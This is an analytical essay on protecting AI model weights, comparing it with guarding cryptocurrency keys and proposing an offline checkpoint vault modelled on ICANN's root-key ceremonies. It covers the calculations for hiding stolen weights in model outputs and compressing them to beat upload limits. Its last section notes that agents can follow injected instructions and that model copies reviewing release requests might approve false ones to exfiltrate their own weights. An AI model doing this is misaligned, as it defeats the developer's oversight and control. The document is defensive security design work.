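Stealing coins lowers the owner's balance on a public ledger, so someone eventually notices, as a customer did at Ronin. Copying weights leaves the original in place. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, based on an interview with Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav of the team behind RAND's 2024 report, points out that a capable thief could take the weights and misuse them without anyone knowing.

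A thief can copy a private key as quietly as model weights, but has to move the coins to profit. An owner who suspects a leak can move them to a new key before the thief does. A developer whose weights have been stolen can change its passwords and close the route the thief used, but nothing it does to the original weights will affect the copy. Reconciliation would not reveal the theft, because a count of the developer's own copies would not include the thief's.

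A hidden label in the weights could help the developer trace a stolen copy if one turns up. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, added a 128-bit label to one layer of a model, with room to record when and where the developer made that copy. Adding the label took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it without errors after some further training. They did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. The developer also has to obtain the stolen weights to read the label, which is unlikely if a foreign intelligence service runs the model in private.

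Coins have their greatest advantage over weights after a theft, because stolen coins can be traced and sometimes frozen. By 12 November 2026, US authorities had frozen more than $2.7 billion of the money stolen from Binance (Sinkewicz, 2026, *US authorities freeze billions in stolen Binance crypto*). Ten days later, Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) put the frozen total at $2.85 billion, or 45% of the loss. The tracing company Elliptic found another $2.35 billion still in wallets linked to the attack. It also traced $149 million to coinjoins, transactions that mix several people's bitcoins to hide who owns which.

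Stolen coins that have been frozen still have to be recovered. The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) reported on 2 December that the first major recovery was about $28 million, less than half a percent of what the hackers took. But the thieves can't spend the frozen coins, and investigators know where much of the rest is.

Nobody can freeze a copied model. The thief doesn't need an issuer's permission to run it, and no ledger records where it goes. Police could seize the thief's computers if they could reach them, but they could never be sure they had found every copy.

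Preventing theft therefore matters more for weights than for coins, which strengthens the case for storing weights offline. But it is harder to tell whether offline storage has protected them. An exchange can check that its cold wallet still holds its coins, but a developer can't rule out theft by checking that its checkpoints are in place, because a thief may have copied them.

### Two terabytes are slow to send

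A private key is typically 32 bytes long and a simple transaction takes a few hundred, so a limit on outgoing data would have to stop nearly all communication to keep either one in. Two terabytes of weights are 16 trillion bits. Over a connection of 10 megabits a second, they take

16 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 1.6 million seconds ≈ 18.5 days

and over a connection of 1 gigabit a second, 4.4 hours. The table also includes the 50 gigabytes a month that RAND would allow out of an isolated network at SL5, and the effect of compressing the weights first.

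| What the thief sends | 1 gigabit a second | 10 megabits a second | 50 gigabytes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private key | Under a second | Under a second | Under a second |
| 2 terabytes of weights | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days | 40 months |
| The same, compressed 16-fold | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 2.5 months |
| The same, compressed 100-fold | 2.7 minutes | 4.4 hours | 12 days |

Developers often compress models two- or fourfold to run them more cheaply. Brown and colleagues point out that a thief can compress a model much further, because he can repair the stolen copy with extra training before he runs it. They compressed a small model about 16-fold, and after repair its score on a multiple-choice test had fallen only from 56.5% to 54.9%.

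The evidence for larger models is weaker. When they compressed a model with nearly five times as many weights to about a tenth of its size, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, although they gave it much less repair training. They suggest that thieves could reach 100-fold compression or more, but they based this on how closely a large model's compressed weights matched the originals, and did not run the restored model to see how well it worked.

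Brown and colleagues also estimate how long a theft would take if the developer inspected all outgoing traffic. The thief would have to hide the weights in the model's answers to accounts that he controls. The time in days is

T = M × c ÷ (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the data each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts and s is the share of that data that can carry stolen weights. They take a model of 2.88 × 10¹³ bits and up to 200,000 accounts, each receiving ten pages of text (240,000 bits) a day, with a tenth of the data available for hiding weights.

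Stealing the weights takes 6,000 days without compression and 188 days with 32-fold compression. If the developer has a 0.1% chance of noticing each day, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing undetected from 0.25% to 83%. If every account also receives one image a day, the compressed theft takes less than four days. These assumptions favour the thief, since the numbers for accounts and hidden data are upper limits and 32-fold compression would damage the model. Even so, a limit that is safe for text can be far too loose for images.

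The developer can use compression too. In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Ryan Greenblatt proposes putting a weaker model, whose theft would matter less, on both sides of the upload limit. The two copies make the same predictions about what the strong model will write, so the secure side has to send only enough data to correct them. Greenblatt estimates optimistically that this could reduce the data to 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, all the answers from a two-terabyte model that writes 10 trillion tokens in its lifetime would add up to 125 gigabytes, a sixteenth of the model's size. A thief who compressed the weights 16-fold would have to replace every answer the model ever gave with stolen data.

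Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that the idea would cheaply force thieves to get past the building's physical security, and a 60% chance that it would be at least a useful line of defence. He is not a security expert, and he was most uncertain about how much text a model produces relative to its size. Developers know this ratio for their own models, but outsiders mostly don't.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, have since tested how far answers can shrink. Having a model restate its answer briefly and then compressing the text reduced the answer to about 3% of its original size. In a more extreme method, a small model asks a large one ten yes-or-no questions and uses the replies to improve its own answer, so only ten bits have to leave the secure side. This closed 23–72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7–38% on harder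 ones. But the small model often did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, and did better on one set of competition mathematics problems, which suggests that much of the gain came from the extra thinking rather than the large model's replies.

A limit on the network also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building. Two terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive, and *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* treats physical removal as the other way to get weights out of a data centre. A network limit doesn't stop an intruder from using the model where it is, either.

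Model weights are large, so limiting a connected machine's network traffic protects them in a way that it can't protect the keys in a hot wallet. Developers therefore depend less on offline storage than exchanges do. Size helps less inside a vault, because there is no network connection to limit and every legitimate release from the vault already puts a full copy on something a person can carry.

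### Lost checkpoints and old models

An exchange that loses its keys permanently loses the coins, whereas a developer that loses a checkpoint can train another model. Jain and colleagues note that this takes months of work and millions of dollars. The new model would not be identical, and the delay could be serious if the lost checkpoint was the known-safe version the developer needed after an attack.

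A vault can have stricter rules than a cold wallet because losing a checkpoint is not final. In the earlier example with a 5% risk for each key, moving from a 3-of-5 rule to a 4-of-5 rule lowers the chance of theft by 0.11 percentage points and raises the chance of a lockout by 2.1 points. That change would leave an exchange worse off, since it loses the same coins either way. It makes sense for a developer if a theft would do more than about 19 times as much harm as a loss, which is plausible for a dangerous model that the developer could afford to train again.

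Models also become obsolete, while a bitcoin from 2011 is as good as a new one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief sending two terabytes at 50 gigabytes a month would need 40 months. At that rate of improvement, the computation needed would fall 32-fold in that time, so the thief might do better to train his own model by then.

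Slowing a thief down therefore helps more with weights than with coins. But ageing also makes it less useful to lock away retired models, because thieves will usually prefer the current one. Offline storage is most useful for a new model that the developer is holding back. An old model that could help someone make a weapon, however, is still dangerous after a better one appears.

### Ideas that leak without the weights

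A thief can also steal the methods that developers use to build their models. Some of these methods are so compact that a person can pass them on in a short conversation or pick them up from a colleague's screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain such methods. The experts they consulted thought even weak attackers could readily exploit people and careless procedures.

AI developers also have techniques worth stealing, and cryptocurrency has no real equivalent. Bitcoin's methods are public, and knowing them doesn't help anyone spend another person's coins. A rival who learned a year's worth of new AI techniques could match a model with about a third of the computation, if progress continued at the rate Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report. The rival would still need chips and data, so stolen ideas are less immediately useful than stolen weights.

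Keeping weights in a vault does very little to keep the techniques behind them secret. It prevents a thief from studying the weights, which can reveal some of those techniques, but the people who invented the techniques can still disclose them.

### Could anyone keep a file in use from a leading state?

Sceptics argue that if a leading state made stealing a file in daily use one of its top priorities, no set of measures could protect the file for two years. Such a state can recruit employees, tamper with equipment before delivery and wait for a mistake. The sceptics also expect companies to reject the strictest measures as too disruptive and adopt weaker ones.

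People who want developers to aim for SL5 reply that the goal is not certainty. One version of it is an 80–90% chance that a top-priority operation fails over two years. Even the lower figure is demanding, because it requires the average chance of theft in any one month to be no more than

1 − 0.8^(1/24) ≈ 0.9%

If the risk stayed at that level, a file would have only about a one in three chance of remaining secret for ten years.

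The sceptics are probably right about models that companies serve today. Employees and software handle those weights constantly, and the Binance hackers needed only a few months to reach a signing service through people and software. Their argument is weaker for a checkpoint that nobody uses, because an attacker can't reach it through everyday work. The sceptics also undervalue delay. If the cost of matching a model keeps halving every eight months, a thief who is held off for two years gets a model he could train himself for an eighth of the original cost.

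## How would an offline checkpoint vault work, and what would still threaten it?

An offline vault suits checkpoints that would be dangerous if stolen and are rarely needed. The developer would encrypt each one before storing it, and several people would have to approve taking it out. Parts of this arrangement have been tried. The operators of the internet's root key have used a similar approval procedure since 2010, and Takei and Shudo tested their cold wallet in a mock-up. Nobody appears to have published a trial of the whole arrangement with model weights.

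### Which checkpoints belong in a vault

The best candidate for the vault is a finished model that the developer has decided not to release, or not to release yet. It may be the developer's most capable model, and as long as nobody is running it, the vault can hold every copy.

A version without safety training is also worth locking up. Researchers use such versions to measure what a model could do if its safeguards failed, and a thief could misuse one immediately. But locking it up achieves little if the developer serves the finished version, because a thief could steal that one and remove its safeguards.

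Retired models are easy to keep offline because people seldom ask for them. But RAND points out that once a developer has published a model's weights, securing particular copies no longer has any value.

A vault backup can't keep a model's weights secret while the model is in service, because other copies are online. But an intruder who deletes or quietly alters the online copies can't reach the one in the vault, so the developer can restore a clean version.

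An offline vault is poorly suited to storing frequent saves during training. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, and a save from which training can resume takes up 12 terabytes because it includes extra numbers for every weight. Copying one save over a link of 10 gigabits a second would take 2 hours 40 minutes, so a developer that saved every hour could not move its saves into the vault fast enough.

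Getting checkpoints out of the vault would be worse than putting them in. Hardware failures often stop large training runs. If a run stopped three times a day, and each restart needed half an hour for approval and 2 hours 40 minutes for copying, the chips would be idle for nine and a half hours a day, or 40% of the time. The developer therefore has to keep recent checkpoints beside the training machines. It could send one a week to the vault, as long as it also erased the older ones from the training machines.

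### Putting a checkpoint in and taking it out

To store a checkpoint, the training cluster encrypts the file with a random key generated for that checkpoint alone. It then encrypts that key with the public half of a master key pair and erases the unencrypted copy. The private half exists only in a hardware security module in the vault, so only the module can recover the checkpoint's key. Key holders don't have to meet to store a checkpoint, just as an exchange can send coins to its cold wallet if it knows the address.

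Because each checkpoint has its own key, releasing one doesn't expose the others. The master key is also easy to replace. With 50 checkpoints of two terabytes each, the module only has to re-encrypt 50 keys of 32 bytes, or 1,600 bytes in total, not the 100 terabytes of weights.

A thief who swapped the public master key for his own could read everything the cluster stored afterwards. Staff therefore have to compare the key's fingerprint with the one the module displays, and check that the module can open the first checkpoint they store.

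The encrypted file enters the vault through a one-way data diode. Nothing can come back through it, so the cluster gets no confirmation that the file arrived intact. A computer in the vault calculates the file's fingerprint, and an employee compares it with the one calculated on the cluster and logs the deposit. Malware can still enter through the diode, so this computer should only check and store the file.

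To take a checkpoint out, someone submits a release request with the checkpoint's name, the purpose, the destination cluster and an expiry date. The destination creates a new key pair, and several employees carry the public key to the vault. Three of five key holders sign the request. The module checks their signatures, recovers the checkpoint's key and re-encrypts it with the destination's public key, so that only the destination can use it. Takei and Shudo propose this method for moving a private key between two secure rooms. They warn that it fails if someone substitutes a different public key on the way.

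Staff then carry the encrypted file to the destination on a disk and deliver the encrypted key separately. When the work is finished, the destination erases its copy in front of a witness. The log should always satisfy

copies released = copies in use + copies destroyed

If the vault has released 12 copies, and staff can find two in use and records of nine destroyed, one is missing.

In Takei and Shudo's trial, each signing required three of four key holders. The first two signings each took more than an hour from entering the room to leaving it, but with practice the participants cut this to 30 minutes. Approving a release could take about as long, and copying two terabytes from a hard disk that reads 250 megabytes a second would add 2.2 hours.

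### Keeping the data offline, or only the key

A developer could leave the encrypted checkpoints on ordinary online storage and keep only the master key in the vault. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026), a paper about running models on small devices outside data centres, similarly assumes that an attacker can easily get the encrypted model but not the key. The encryption it uses lets a device detect changes to the file, but doesn't stop an attacker from making the stored file unusable.

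| Question | Data and key offline | Only the key offline |
|---|---|---|
| What can an online intruder copy? | Nothing in the vault | The encrypted files, which he can't read |
| What can he delete? | Nothing in the vault | Every online copy |
| What if the key leaks years later? | He still has to get the disk | He can open any file he copied earlier |
| What do staff carry for each release? | A disk and a key | A key |
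| How long does a release take? | Hours, or longer if the disk has to travel far | About half an hour, plus an ordinary network transfer |

Keeping the data offline mainly takes staff time and causes delays, while the difference in equipment costs is small. Takei and Shudo spent about $3,000 on computers, printers, cameras and storage, and estimated that a room in a data centre would cost at least a few thousand dollars a month. Two offline copies of 50 two-terabyte checkpoints need 200 terabytes of disks, which would cost $5,000 at an illustrative $25 a terabyte. Online and offline storage both also need hardware security modules, and a room built to resist spies would cost far more than the office used in the trial.

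Keeping the key offline is probably enough for training checkpoints and most retired models. A second barrier is worthwhile for an unreleased model that could help someone make a weapon.

An outside body could also hold the key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes model locking, a proposal in which AI chips encrypt the weights during training. Researchers could train and test the model, but nobody could deploy it elsewhere until a regulator, or several parties acting together, supplied the key. This would protect against the developer's own managers as well as thieves, but it requires chips with the encryption built in.

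### The signing ceremony for the internet's root key

The best-documented offline key outside cryptocurrency protects the Domain Name System, which translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. The system's operators sign its answers so that computers can detect forgeries, and the chain of signatures starts with a single private key, called the root key. Someone who stole this key could forge signed answers for any name, but would also have to get them to victims. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's names and addresses, keeps the key in hardware security modules at two American sites.

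Every three months, key holders meet at one of the sites to sign the keys that the company Verisign uses for the system's daily work. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), written by a Verisign engineer, describes how staff take a module and a laptop out of a safe. The laptop starts from a read-only disc, and the key holders activate the module with smart cards.

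Verisign's signing request arrives on a USB stick. The laptop calculates the request's fingerprint and displays it as a list of words, which in one case began "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur". A Verisign representative reads out the words for the request the company sent, and the others compare them with the screen before the module signs.

IANA, the part of ICANN's work that includes managing the root, sets the rules in its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025). KSK, or key signing key, is the root key's technical name. Activating the module requires cards from three of seven key holders, who come from separate organisations and can't be affiliated with ICANN or Verisign. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) adds that the key holders can't enter the site without an escort. Their cards are in a second safe, and nobody may know both safes' combinations.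 The staff and the key holders therefore need each other to activate the module.

Seven other people each hold a share of the key that encrypts the backups, and rebuilding the key takes five shares. If a thief had an independent 5% chance of getting each share, his chance of getting five would be about 1 in 166,000, compared with 1 in 270 if three were enough. The higher requirement makes sense because the shares are kept outside ICANN's guarded sites, in bank deposit boxes and similar places. Once a year, each holder has to prove that they still have their share.

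ICANN broadcasts the ceremonies and publishes the scripts, logs and camera footage. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) documents the August 2026 ceremony, when ICANN was about to replace the root key. Participants signed several alternative sets of keys so that ICANN could go ahead with the change, postpone it or reverse it. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), ICANN made the switch on schedule on 11 October but was looking into reports of problems on some systems.

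ICANN can also replace the root key in an emergency. IANA's *KSK Emergency Rollover Plan* applies whenever the operators suspect the key has been stolen or lost. A developer has no such remedy for a stolen checkpoint.

The ceremony has had trouble with availability. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) announced that a safe had malfunctioned the day before a ceremony. APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), written by one of the key holders, reports that drilling the safe open took two days. The ceremony could still take place, three days late, because three key holders were able to stay.

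Two months later, the pandemic kept most of the key holders at home. Four of them sent in the keys to their deposit boxes so that staff could stand in for them, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*. The Register (2020) reported that the participants made enough signatures for nine months instead of the usual three.

The internet's naming system could tolerate these disruptions because its operators prepare signatures in advance. A developer can't prepare for delays as safely, because keeping a checkpoint ready means leaving a full copy outside the vault.

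Nobody has publicly reported a theft of the root key. That is encouraging, but the key is easier to protect than a cold wallet. A thief can't sell it for coins, and it signs only one kind of record, so an improper request is easy to recognise. Even so, the ceremonies rarely go exactly to plan. One key holder wrote for LACNIC, the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, that after two years he had finally attended one with no exceptions to the script.

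### When the signed request differs from the one on the screen

Suppose a developer wants to restore an unreleased model to its safety-testing cluster, but an intruder controls the computer on which the key holders review release requests. The screen shows the right model and cluster, but the request sent to their signing devices contains the public key of the intruder's machine. Three key holders sign, much as Bybit's executives did, and the module encrypts the checkpoint's key for the intruder.

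If only the key was offline, the intruder may already have the encrypted file and can now open it. If the file was offline too, staff will carry the disk to the real testing cluster, which won't be able to decrypt it. The intruder still has to copy or steal the disk, and the failed restoration will alert the developer unless staff dismiss it as a technical fault and try again.

The table shows how five safeguards could catch the false request.

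| Safeguard | How it catches the request | How the intruder could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Separately built display | A second system decodes the data going to the signing devices and shows an unknown destination | He alters a record that both systems use to identify the cluster |
| Fixed list of destinations | The module refuses a public key that is not on its list | He controls a listed cluster or can change the list |
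| Proof of the machine's identity | His machine cannot produce a valid report signed by one of the developer's chips | He forges the report or controls a genuine machine |
| Delay before release | Someone compares the pending release with the testing team's original request and cancels it | That person relies on the same false screen |
| Count of copies | The vault has released a copy that no cluster received | He has already opened the model by the time of the count |

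The fixed list probably gives the most protection for the effort. A developer has few clusters that are secure enough for such a model, so the list can be short and will seldom change. The module should enforce it, and a separate group should have to approve changes.

The root-key ceremony's spoken check shows that the request on the laptop is the one Verisign sent. A vault could use the same check, but if an intruder altered the testing team's request before anyone calculated its fingerprint, the words would match even though the request was false. The person who asked for the checkpoint should therefore calculate the fingerprint on a computer that has no connection to the approval system.

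The destination cluster has to prove its identity to the offline vault by answering a fresh challenge. The module generates a random number, which staff carry to the cluster. The cluster's chips sign the number together with a report on their software, and staff carry the answer back. An old report won't work because it contains the wrong number. Thiergart and colleagues propose building an identity key into each AI chip during manufacture for this kind of proof. The vault also needs a list of the developer's own chips, since an intruder could buy a genuine chip. An intruder who can physically attack the hardware could still forge a report.

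A one-day delay would hardly affect a safety test, but it could be damaging if the developer needed a clean model after an attack. The developer could allow a shorter delay for one recovery cluster that it had prepared and checked in advance.

Some of these safeguards have been used elsewhere for years. Trail of Bits writes that leading blockchain financial services use restrictions of this kind to protect billions of dollars. Using them to release model weights is still a proposal, and chips that meet the draft SL5 standard's requirements for proving identity may not be available in time.

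### Other weaknesses a vault would inherit

A developer might let a backup service release checkpoints automatically when a cluster fails. An intruder who took over that service could empty the vault, much as the hackers emptied hot wallets at Binance through the signing service. Recovery from ordinary crashes should therefore use the recent saves outside the vault.

Five key holders give little protection if one manager can tell them all to sign. The developer could choose them from different departments and include at least one outsider. It could also rotate the duty to make collusion harder, as the US government guidance in Thiergart and colleagues' draft suggests. Outsiders are less convenient, because they may be unwilling or unable to come when needed. The root key's holders aren't contractually obliged to do the job, and when they couldn't travel in 2020, their keys ended up with the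 staff they were supposed to check.

The Ronin thief used a permission that nobody had removed, so permissions for a vault should expire automatically. The root key's signatures are valid for at most 21 days. A release request could similarly lapse after a day or two, and it could work only once. The developer also has to end people's access when they leave. The root-key sites change a safe's combination when they replace someone who knows it.

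Tampered hardware could leak the master key. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to inspect critical components before use and periodically afterwards, using X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. The root-key operators compare the serial numbers of each new module and its sealed bag with the records from the module's acceptance test. This would reveal whether someone had swapped the module after the test, but not whether someone had altered a chip before it. A developer could encrypt each checkpoint's key in two layers, using modules from different manufacturers, so that a thief would have to defeat both. But if the developer lost either master key and had no backups, it would lose the checkpoint.

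Copies left outside the vault may be the hardest problem. Before a checkpoint enters the vault, it has been on training machines and probably on test clusters and backup systems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes confining a model's weights to a few physical locations from training onwards, under security that another party can verify. That would make copies much easier to count, but protection against the most capable states could take many years to build. In the meantime, developers could encrypt stored copies from the start. Destroying the key would then make any forgotten copy useless, unless it had already been decrypted.

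Under ICANN's rules, if staff lose track of a backup of a new root key on its way to another site, they must treat the key as compromised and never put it into use. A developer could likewise treat a missing checkpoint as stolen, and it should decide in advance how to respond. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) has separate instructions for closed sites, absent key holders, a compromised key and a lost one. A vault needs similar instructions, including whom to warn about a leaked model.

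### AI agents in the release process

Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard mainly for developers that are close to automating AI research. Models doing that research would need old checkpoints for some of their experiments. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software themselves, could soon both prepare and check the requests to release these checkpoints.

Agents could submit far more requests than people can examine. If each approval takes half an hour, one group of key holders can handle 16 in an eight-hour day. If agents submitted 200 a day, the developer would be tempted to approve them in bulk or automatically, and the vault would in effect become a hot wallet. Checkpoints that experiments need every day should therefore stay in a protected research cluster.

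An agent that prepares requests can also mislead the people who approve them. It may choose the wrong checkpoint by mistake, or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file. Thiergart and colleagues warn about inputs designed to deceive models that review code, and consider the best available defences insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Key holders should therefore read the decoded request rather than rely on an agent's summary of it. The separate display is also much less useful if one agent wrote the software for both displays, because they may share a flaw.

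Several copies of one model are a poor substitute for several key holders. If each reviewer misses a well-disguised false request 5% of the time, three independent reviewers would all miss it only once in 8,000 times. But three copies of the same model may all fall for the same trick, leaving the risk close to 5%. The copies might also approve a false request on purpose, for example to get their own weights out.

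Agents could still help by raising objections. During the delay before a release, an agent could compare the pending request with the cluster's records and cancel the request if they didn't match. An attacker who deceived this agent could block a genuine restoration or keep the agent from objecting, but would still need three people to approve a release in order to steal the weights. The agent should have no access to the module, the destination list or the software that runs the key holders' display.

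This division of work is a proposal, and there is little evidence about how effective it would be. The closest public case, the compromised AI tool at Binance, is too poorly documented to help.
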